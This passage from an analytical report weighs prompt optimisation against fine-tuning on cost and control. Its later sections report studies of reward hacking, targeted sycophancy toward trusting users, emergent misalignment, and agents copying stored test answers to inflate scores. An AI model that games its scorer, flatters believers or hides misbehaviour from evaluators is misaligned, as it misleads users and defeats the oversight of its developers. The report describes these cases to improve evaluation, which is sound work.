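The costs in the table are for the baseline prompts. Databricks estimated them by applying published prices to each model's input and output tokens on the benchmark.

With the prompt that Sonnet 4 wrote, gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2 points higher than Opus 4.1 did with its baseline prompt. (The post's summary gives the lead as about 3%, which is presumably a relative figure.) The new prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 4.3 points, so it must have started 2.1 points behind, and its gain was about twice the original gap. But Opus 4.1 gained more from its own prompt search and finished 4.2 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Measured against optimised Opus 4.1, gpt-oss-120b started 8.5 points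 behind and closed about half the gap. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B also closed about half the gap to GPT-4.1 Mini when all three models had GEPA prompts.

Even with its longer, optimised prompt, gpt-oss-120b cost about a ninetieth as much to serve as Opus 4.1 with the baseline prompt. A company that insists on the best extraction would still choose optimised Opus, which scored 4.2 points higher at roughly 90 times the price. Using a stronger model to optimise the prompt made little difference here, since gpt-oss-120b gained nearly as much from prompts it wrote itself.

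### Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the same kind of task

Databricks also compared GEPA with supervised fine-tuning, using GPT-4.1 on a subset of IE Bench. The costs below take the fine-tuned model as 100.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Gain in points | Serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.9 | 100 |
| GEPA prompt | 2.1 | about 80 |
| Fine-tuned, then given a GEPA prompt | 4.8 | about 122 |

A difference of 0.2 points is practically a tie. The combined gain of 4.8 is more interesting because it exceeds the sum of the separate gains. This fits the idea behind BetterTogether that a model may need a different prompt after training, but one result on a subset could also be partly luck.

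GEPA is cheaper than fine-tuning because of OpenAI's pricing. The fine-tuned model costs 100 with its ordinary prompt and 122 with the longer GEPA prompt. The original model costs 80 with a GEPA prompt, which is consistent with OpenAI charging about 50% more per token for a fine-tuned model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't pay that premium, so a fine-tuned model with an ordinary prompt would probably be cheaper for it to serve than the original model with a GEPA prompt.

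The researchers did not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI had not released it when they ran this comparison. They found that GPT-4.1 with both prompting and fine-tuning came within 0.3% of gpt-oss-120b with a GEPA prompt, but cost 15 times as much to serve. Choosing a cheaper model therefore saved far more than choosing between prompting and fine-tuning. It is unknown whether fine-tuning would have improved gpt-oss-120b further.

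Airbnb fine-tuned a much smaller model. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier with 2 billion effective parameters that checks whether content breaks the company's rules on pricing and payment. On 10,000 held-out examples, it matched the quality of frontier models at roughly 1% of the cost. They argue that better prompting "has limits", and compare it to a school exercise in which no instructions for making a sandwich are detailed enough to prevent every silly mistake. A stronger reason to fine-tune is that Airbnb needs a score within 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time to process a long prompt and none to generate several paragraphs of reasoning.

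### How much the Databricks study can support

Databricks scored the models on a held-out test set that is not public, and no one has independently replicated the results. The post does not give the number of test documents or show how much the scores vary between runs, so readers cannot tell whether a lead of 2.2 points is larger than the noise. It also omits the baseline prompt and mentions only that the prompts for the gpt-oss and GPT-5 models included the structure of the required record.

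The comparison may have favoured gpt-oss-120b. The researchers tried each gpt-oss and GPT-5 model at several reasoning settings and reported the best score, but they describe no similar search for the Claude models.

The company also has a commercial interest in the result. The post ends with an invitation for customers to use prompt optimisation in Agent Bricks, and four of its ten authors also worked on the paper that introduced GEPA. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a company selling a cheaper route had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well Opus 4.1 did after optimisation. The pattern matches tests on public benchmarks, but the exact figures deserve less trust. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratio of 90 is based on old prices.

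### A banking agent at 7% of the inference cost

A more recent report, *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), published by O'Reilly Media on 4 December, describes an agent for banking tasks. Nambiar starts from the observation that different models can fail in different ways when given the same prompt. The experiment adapted the instructions to each model and measured success on held-out tasks at three budget settings.

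In one configuration, the system also sent difficult situations to a larger model. That configuration should not count as evidence about instructions, because the larger model did some of the work. In an invented example, a small model solves 80 of 100 tasks and costs 2% as much per task as a large one. A router then sends the ten hardest tasks to the large model, which solves eight of them, where the small model had solved two. The score rises to 86 with no change to the instruction, and the cost is (90 × 2% + 10 × 100%) / 100, or about 12% of what the large model would cost alone.

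Only the configurations in which the smaller model handled everything can show what an adapted instruction achieved. A company choosing a system may still find the routed version more useful, and Nambiar reports end-to-end inference costs.

The 7% figure doesn't include developer time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with one, but a bank would have to build its own, perhaps by having staff review a sample of conversations. For a small service, the cost of developer time and of building this check could exceed the saving on inference.

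Delegation can save a lot of money without any prompt search. In *Delegent* (Lin, 2026), a frontier model stays in charge of every task but hands simple jobs, such as running tests or searching documents, to a small model on the user's own hardware. With a 27-billion-parameter helper, spending on the frontier model fell by 67% for long coding tasks and 59% for searches, with no loss in performance. A 2-billion-parameter helper cut the coding cost by 66%. Most of the saving came from a short instruction that reserved the main coding work for the frontier model. The instruction divides the work between the models but does not make the small model any better at the main task.

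*Inference-Time Distillation*, by Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, offers another way to cut costs with frozen models. The method picks new worked examples for each input and uses self-consistency cascades, which typically sample a cheap model several times and call a stronger one if the answers disagree. The cascades are another form of routing, so their savings belong with the routed results.

### What a longer prompt adds to every request

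A prompt search happens once, but the worker reads the resulting prompt on every call. The cost of a call is

cost = (instruction tokens + input tokens) × input price + output tokens × output price

This example uses invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A worker with a 100-token instruction reads a 900-token request and writes a 200-token answer, which costs $0.001 for input and $0.001 for output, or $0.002 in total. The optimised instruction has 1,100 tokens and makes the worker write out its steps, which lengthens the answer to 400 tokens. Input and output now cost $0.002 each, or $0.004 in total. Half of the increase comes from the longer answer, which is easy to overlook when comparing prompts by length.

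The instructions' share of the cost depends on the task. A page of instructions adds little to the cost of reading a 100-page contract, but it can cost several times as much to read as the film review that the worker classifies.

Agents multiply the expense because they usually resend the instruction and the conversation so far at every step. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites data from the company Vantage in which input tokens account for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

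Caching greatly reduces the cost of resending instructions at every step. The provider stores the processed form of text that stays the same at the start of each request, and charges less to reuse it. Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, measured one run of a planning agent on a Claude Sonnet model. The figures imply that storing a token cost 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back cost 0.1 times. At those rates, an extra 1,000 tokens of instruction over 40 steps cost as much as 1,250 + 39 × 100 = 5,150 ordinary input tokens, compared with 40,000 without caching.

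In that run, cache traffic made up 97% of the billable tokens. Ward weighted input and output tokens equally, but providers usually charge several times more for output, so cache traffic's share of the bill was somewhat lower. Caching suits the fixed instructions that GEPA produces, but helps less with Advisor Models, whose advice changes with every input.

### Trading accuracy against length

Optimised prompts tend to grow because most searches score them only on accuracy. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, June 2026) introduces an optimiser that also considers length. In each round, one component rewrites the current prompts to make them more accurate, and another tries to cut 10% to 20% of their tokens. CRAFT then keeps up to four prompts that no other prompt beats on both measures, spread across the range from short to accurate. The developer chooses among them at the end.

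The comparison method was SCULPT, which uses the same rewriting component but ignores length. GPT-5 was both the worker and the optimiser model. In the table, the shortest usable prompt is the shortest one that kept at least 95% of the starting prompt's score, so it may not be the prompt with the best score.

| Task | Start: score | Start: tokens | SCULPT: best score | SCULPT: shortest usable | CRAFT: best score | CRAFT: shortest usable |
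|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 54.0 | 607 | 61.0 | 1,607 | 62.0 | 613 |
| Emotions in comments | 34.0 | 794 | 37.0 | 2,590 | 37.5 | 484 |
| Pronouns | 76.6 | 512 | 82.3 | 1,240 | 77.7 | 225 |
| Causal judgement | 68.5 | 499 | 76.9 | 1,784 | 74.2 | 351 |
| Formal fallacies | 71.8 | 526 | 73.9 | 1,219 | 90.4 | 245 |
| Translation errors | 62.1 | 419 | 71.7 | 1,290 | 68.4 | 190 |
| Average | 61.2 | 560 | 67.1 | 1,622 | 68.4 | 351 |

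SCULPT gained six points on average, but even its shortest usable prompts were nearly three times as long as the originals. CRAFT gained slightly more, and some of its usable prompts were about a third shorter than the originals.

The formal fallacies task accounts for CRAFT's higher average. On the other five tasks, SCULPT gained 6.7 points and CRAFT 4.9, so ignoring prompt length did improve accuracy somewhat. On formal fallacies, a method that only deletes words carrying little information raised the score from 71.8 to 98.9, with a usable prompt of 254 tokens. Something in the original prompt was apparently misleading GPT-5, so deleting parts of a prompt is worth trying as well as adding to it.

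Whether a longer prompt is worth its cost depends on the value of a correct answer. Suppose the longer prompt adds 1,000 tokens to each call and raises accuracy by four points. At $1 per million tokens, 1,000 calls cost an extra $1 and produce 40 more correct answers, or 2.5 cents per additional correct answer. That would be cheap for reviewing contracts but might be too expensive for sorting comments.

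Kumar and colleagues count only the tokens in the prompt, so their results do not show whether a shorter prompt also led to shorter answers. They averaged two runs per method, all on classification and short-answer tasks. The starting prompts were already several hundred tokens long, and a one-line prompt would leave much less to cut.

### What it costs to find the prompt

The computing cost of a search is often small. GEPA cost about $14 per benchmark with GPT-4.1 Mini. On the harmful-content task, CRAFT made 384 calls to write candidates and about 1,600 to check them over eight rounds.

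Agents cost more because each rollout is a whole conversation. In Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, GPT-5-mini handled 40 simulated telecoms support conversations at $0.0292 each and succeeded in 55% of them. At that price, the 3,936 rollouts that GEPA used on average with Qwen3 8B would cost about $115. Quesma reports that rewriting the prompt raised the success rate by 22%. If the increase is relative, it means about five more successes in 40, too few to be sure that the rewrite helped.

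People's time can easily cost more than the computing. Someone has to collect examples, decide the correct outputs and write the scoring software. GEPA's search on HotpotQA used 450 items, about as many as Google Cloud recommends for supervised fine-tuning, so prompt search doesn't necessarily save on labelling. Both routes also need labelled items for the final test.

| Cost | Prompt search | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
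|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples with a scorer, ideally one that explains failures | Examples with correct outputs | Examples with an automatic scorer |
| Computing, once | Hundreds to thousands of rollouts | A training run | Tens or hundreds of thousands of rollouts, plus training |
| Each request | A longer prompt and often a longer answer | A short prompt, but possibly a higher price per token or dedicated hardware | The same as for supervised fine-tuning |
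| New base model | Test the old prompt and search again if necessary | Train again | Train again |

### The break-even number of requests

A company that switches from a large model to an optimised small one pays the one-off costs first and then saves a little on each request. It breaks even after

N = optimisation cost / (large model's cost per call − small model's cost per call)

The small model's cost must include its longer prompt and answers. In an invented example, a company spends $100 on the search, $800 on labelling 400 documents and $1,100 on two days of an engineer's time, which comes to $2,000. The large model costs $0.030 per call, and the small one costs $0.004 with its optimised prompt. Then

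N = 2,000 / (0.030 − 0.004) ≈ 77,000

The company recovers its money in 11 weeks at 1,000 requests a day, but takes more than a year at 200 a day. If the company had counted only the $100 search, it would have expected to break even after about 3,800 requests.

The formula assumes that the two models' answers are equally good. Suppose the small model makes one more mistake in every 100 calls, and each mistake costs $3 to fix. These mistakes add $0.03 per call, which is more than the saving of $0.026, so the company would never break even. A few points of accuracy can matter more than a large difference in price, which is one reason a company might still pay for optimised Opus 4.1.

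Databricks calculated lifetime costs at several request volumes. Optimisation made up a large share of the total at 1,000 requests, serving made up most of it at 100,000, and the cost of optimisation was negligible at 10 million. At 100,000 requests, gpt-oss-120b with a GEPA prompt was by far the cheapest option, while fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and optimised Sonnet 4 cost about the same as each other. These totals cover only optimisation and serving. Adding labelling and staff time would raise the number of requests needed to break even but make little difference at 10 million.

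Request volume also helps to explain Airbnb's choice. Gibson and Elmalaha report that their classifier handles thousands of calls per minute. Even at 2,000 a minute, or 2.9 million a day, training and dedicated hardware add very little to the cost of each call. A service with a few hundred requests a day would leave the same hardware idle most of the time, and paying an API provider per token would probably be cheaper.

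### Paying again when the model changes

A break-even calculation also needs a time limit, because the company may have to replace the small model before it has recovered its costs. In the invented example, a company with 200 requests a day needs 385 days to break even. If its provider retires the model after six months and the company has to spend the whole $2,000 again, the switch loses money.

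The second search should cost less than the first because the labelled examples and scoring software can be reused. The company in the example would pay for another $100 search and perhaps a day of checking. It may not need even that, since prompts often transfer to a newer model, particularly a stronger one. Fine-tuned weights are tied to their base model, but the training data can be reused. A company that downloads an open-weight model can keep running the old version to avoid a forced replacement, but it then misses the improvements in newer models.

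Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* argues that a business should now assume that any model it depends on could disappear through a security incident, a policy conflict or a geopolitical shift, and build its systems so that every model can be replaced. Microsoft is promoting its own system for doing this, but the advice is sound for prompts. A company that keeps its test items and can rerun the prompt search in an afternoon loses much less when a model is retired than one that has kept only the finished prompt.

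## Control: inspecting, reversing and enforcing a change in behaviour

Besides accuracy and cost, a developer choosing between an instruction and a weight update may also need to find out what an optimiser changed, keep the change from affecting other tasks, reverse it if it causes trouble, and rely on the model to keep behaving as intended. Written instructions are better for the first three, though by less than it first seems, and worse for the fourth.

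| | Written instruction | Trained prompter or advisor | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the change? | Yes, but they may misjudge its effects | Only the text that it writes | Not directly |
| Does it affect other tasks? | Only requests that include the text | Only requests that include its text | Potentially every request to the model |
| Can they undo it? | Delete or edit the text | Remove the text and the extra model | Restore the old weights, but removing part of the change is hard |
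| Does the behaviour hold? | Depends on wording and on the rest of the input | The same | Less dependent on wording, but can still vary with context |

### Reading what changed

Reading an optimised prompt can show how a system reaches its score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA on agents that could obtain hidden information through a designated query channel. The saved prompts for two Qwen models contained rules for predicting that information from visible features of the task. With these rules, the agents could decide well without using the channel, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

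However, the prompt's text does not record why each line is there. Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that GEPA's search is a black box, because it rewrites the prompt without labelling the fault each edit is meant to fix. When they started GEPA from a defective prompt on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own optimiser separates guessing what is wrong from rewriting the prompt, and labels each guess.

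The most direct comparison with weights concerns reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how the scorer calculates it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards and ran both GEPA and reinforcement learning on them:

- **Hinted questions.** Half the multiple-choice questions come with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favours following it.
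- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users describe mistaken or speculative beliefs. The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones.
- **Word chains.** The model links words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", then criticises its own chain. A model grades the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link costs marks.

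The researchers checked whether GEPA's prompts described the hack and whether the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. Among systems that hacked at similar rates, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the reasoning did on all three tasks. The sycophancy prompt gave a complete procedure for sorting users into sceptics, whose beliefs the worker should debunk, and believers, whose beliefs it should confirm. The models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not share a user's delusion, but very rarely mentioned choosing their answer by how trusting the user was.

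The test favours prompts somewhat. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can hack without reasoning in writing, and they did not try to find the hack by examining the weights. A prompt also shows only what the optimiser had to add. In an early version of the word-chain task, the worker often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the optimiser did not need to add an instruction to omit it.

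Trained prompters are harder to inspect than the text they write. Google's researchers could read the one prompt their policy produced and ignore the policy's weights. An advisor writes new text for every input, so a developer can read each piece of advice but can't tell in advance what the advisor will recommend for a rare input.

### Spill-over into other tasks

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented almost the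 same code as material for a security course. The first model had apparently learned the intent behind the examples as well as the bad code.

Domingues and colleagues have since measured the effect in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each kind they calculated

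shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaves on 10% of items before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves on every item.

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
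| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that newer models are safe to fine-tune. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and LoRA altered the attention calculations in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on it. Gemma 4 had a low average change but shifted by 0.425 in deception. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability. Each figure comes from only one training run per dataset.

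Fine-tuning alone did not cause these shifts. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning sharply raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered, sometimes to its maximum after as few as 100 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially damaged the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although training on harmful data did more damage. These findings are hard to reconcile with the near-zero shifts in the matched copies. The difference may arise because those copies learned from well-behaved answers to the same prompts that had produced misbehaviour,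 while the GSM8K solutions contain no refusals. Developers should therefore retest refusals after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

A frozen worker avoids this risk on requests that do not include the new instruction. Asawa and colleagues also tested whether leaving an advisor in place affects unrelated tasks. They used advisors trained on users' preferences for review length and styles of mathematics teaching to advise GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy was essentially the same as without advice, which is reassuring about mathematics but is little evidence about refusals. Advice can also harm performance on the task it is meant to improve. An untrained advisor meant to help Gemini 2.5 Flash repair software in fewer steps cut the share of successful repairs from 61.2% to 52.6%, and training the advisor brought it back to 61.2%.

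### Undoing all or part of a change

A developer who has kept the original prompt or weights can easily undo a whole change by restoring them. With LoRA, the developer only has to drop the added matrices. Prompts and weights differ more when the developer wants to keep the useful part of a change and remove the rest.

Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages that described hacking from GEPA's prompts. Hacking generally became less common, the flawed reward fell and performance on the intended goal rose, but in a few cases the model missed something. One leftover line described the worker as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it more likely to copy a wrong answer from a fake script in the question. Another recommended words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the worker went on confirming delusions in pseudoscientific language.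 Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful human reader could find such remnants, which seems plausible for a one-page prompt. They also developed a way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that do not contribute to the reward, which leaves less to read.

Model weights contain no passages that someone could delete to undo a change. The robot-arm researchers could scale down their whole update, but that weakened the wanted behaviour along with the side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a more precise attempt, which targets a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and carries the broad misbehaviour. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition to misbehave.

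The same experiments show that freezing a model does not guarantee good behaviour. When the researchers added the pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. The model already had the capacity to misbehave, and a bad instruction might bring it out too. Similarly, GEPA's sycophancy prompts led a frozen worker to encourage delusions.

It can also be hard to tell whether further training has removed an unwanted behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* covers an Anthropic study of a model that had learned to hack rewards and then misbehaved more widely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback only partly corrected the misbehaviour. The model seemed well behaved in chat but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the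 problem was solved.

When a system combines changes to the prompt and the weights, the two are harder to separate. The weights from Fast-Slow Training work best with their own prompt, so deleting it would remove much of the improvement. A bad instruction can also keep affecting behaviour after it is deleted, if the developer has used answers the worker gave under that instruction as training data.

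### Whether the worker keeps to an instruction

Other text in the worker's input can override an instruction. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running prompt optimisation on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. Some prompts included a command to use tools, and the worker kept trying to use them in test environments that had none. A polite note to stop, placed further down, had no effect because the original command came first. The worker stopped trying only when the new instruction came at the top of the section on resources and included a statement that it took priority.

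Wahi also tried, over six rounds, to make a model's ratings of 54 code repositories agree with reference ratings. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric never raised exact agreement above its starting 46.3%, and it fell as low as 42.6%. Requiring the model to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that a model can ignore rubric text, but can't choose a score before writing its reasons if it must write them first. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is thin, because agreement rose by only three repositories, from 25 to 28, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

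A model can also break a rule that it identifies in its own reasoning. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B definitions of acceptable and unacceptable ways to persuade. Before any training, this guidance reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per game by only 6.2% and 13.8%. When reinforcement learning then rewarded only the outcome, the models quickly returned to the forbidden tactics, even though their reasoning identified which ones the prompt ruled out. A frozen worker cannot drift in this way because it receives no further training, but the small reductions before training show that a list of prohibitions may achieve little.

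Irrelevant text can do as much harm as a conflicting command. Trivia added to the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME-2025 score from 76% to 10%. The clean prompt that Agrawal and colleagues started from contained the same formatting rule, so the rule alone was not the cause. The model failed mostly on format, so the drop doesn't show that it lost its ability to do mathematics. Few stray sentences will do as much harm, but even a trivial-looking change to a production prompt is a good reason to rerun the tests.

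Fine-tuning can make behaviour less dependent on wording, as it did when Raja and Vats renamed the labels for their GPT-2 models. But neither fine-tuning nor an optimised instruction guarantees that a model will follow a rule. If a rule must always hold, it is safer to enforce it with ordinary code that checks the output, for example by rejecting replies in the wrong format or blocking forbidden actions.

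### Higher scores without better work

The optimiser can also succeed in raising a score while making the system worse at its job. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* gives a clear example. The worker sends queries about law, finance and healthcare to the right specialist and should reject everything else. The overall score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid queries, a, and its accuracy at rejecting the rest, b:

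score = 2ab / (a + b)

| Prompt for Qwen3.5 2B | Valid queries | Rejection | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.42 | 90.74 | 90.58 |
| Optimised examples | 93.78 | 56.40 | 70.43 |
| GEPA | 93.52 | 72.39 | 81.61 |

With the optimised examples, the model gained about three points on its own topics and lost 34 points on rejection. Its rejection rate for questions about machine learning fell from 77% with the plain prompt to under 2%. A company that measured only valid queries would have seen an improvement. The example search used 30 training queries, so the drop may reflect poor generalisation from a small sample rather than the optimiser exploiting a flaw in the metric.

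Wahi's production systems provide cases where the score itself was at fault:

- **Copying the judge's vocabulary.** A model graded the worker's explanations and favoured certain terms. The optimiser told the worker to open every explanation with a set passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the worker was no better at finding defects.
- **Replacing the rubric with a placeholder.** A model that rated code lost its instructions and began to write unusable answers. The software silently replaced each one with a rating of 3 out of 5. This was closer to the human average than the original ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the empty prompt won.
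- **Deleting correct rules.** A fault in the data marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser treated the worker's correct objection as an error and removed the tax rules from the prompt.

A reader of these prompts would spot the missing rubric at once. They might mistake the set passage for good legal style, though, and would need some knowledge of tax to notice that the deleted tax rules were correct. Being able to read the prompts makes gaming easier to find, but someone qualified still has to look for it.

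In a fourth case, some agents could open files on the test machine, found stored results there and copied the expected answers. Reading the prompt would not have exposed this. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to files. A badly written test case exposed the copying because it expected the worker to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes such impossible cases so that a perfect score prompts an investigation.

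Wahi's system also applies fixed checks that a model's approval cannot override. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, these checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these followed a fall in the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total seems to slightly overstate what the checks prevented, because it includes the empty rubric, which Wahi says the automatic selection had promoted before a person noticed.

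*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small calculation to show why allowing only small edits is not a sufficient safeguard either. Suppose a worker chooses among three answers with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the scorer mistakenly gives the second a score of 1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average score | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
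| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Large change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.15 | 0.280 |
| Small change | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.40 | 0.013 |

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The small change exploits the scorer's mistake, while a change about 20 times as large moves away from it. Limits on the length of edits are even less informative, because one added line can alter a worker's behaviour more than a page can.

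Prompt searches may be worse than reinforcement learning at finding flaws to exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced more novel, specific and feasible loopholes in regulations than searches that left the model's weights unchanged. EvoPrompt's loopholes appeared the most severe, but many were implausible. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, no prompt matched the reward from reinforcement learning on two of the three tasks. However, a search that misses exploits may also miss legitimate strategies.

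### What a plain-prompt score can miss

A capability evaluation tries to establish what a model can do, often to help a developer or government decide whether it is safe to release. If the evaluators use a plain prompt, they may measure the prompt's shortcomings along with the model's. On the routing benchmark, Granite 4 Tiny, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 54.29 with the plain prompt, below the 70.32 of the smaller Granite 3.3 2B. It could route most queries, but with that prompt it rejected nearly two thirds of the valid ones. A different prompt template, with no examples and no search, raised its score to 83.05. An evaluator who had stopped at the first prompt would have ranked Granite 4 Tiny below the smaller model and underestimated what it could do.

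The risk is greater on harder tasks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD processor, with up to ten attempts to correct each one, and measured how much of the chip's vector-processing capacity the programs used. The average was 4.25%, rising to 26.85% with a single prompt from GEPA. GEPA could consult passages from technical manuals during the search and worked on the same tasks that the researchers reported. The higher figure therefore shows what a determined user with the manuals could get from an unchanged model on those tasks, but does not predict performance on new ones. Evaluators of a dangerous capability often want to know what such a user could achieve.

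Testing a model with even an optimised prompt underestimates what training could bring out. On translation from Kalamang, Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.17 before adaptation, 38.98 with a trained advisor and 42.38 after direct reinforcement learning, so the advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct reinforcement learning. Anyone can train an open-weight model, so evaluators who test only instructions will miss some of what users could achieve with it.

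The search also needs safeguards, or the evaluation could overstate what the worker can do. The contract agents that copied stored answers, for example, would have looked perfect. Evaluators should therefore report scores on unseen items and keep the answers where the worker cannot reach them.

Tests that use only a few questions can also miss misbehaviour. The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on it, and in 68% of pairs the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the standard test but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Domingues and colleagues advise evaluators to measure each behaviour separately, compare it with that of the model before fine-tuning and of a harmlessly trained copy, and check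 whether the model has also lost ability.
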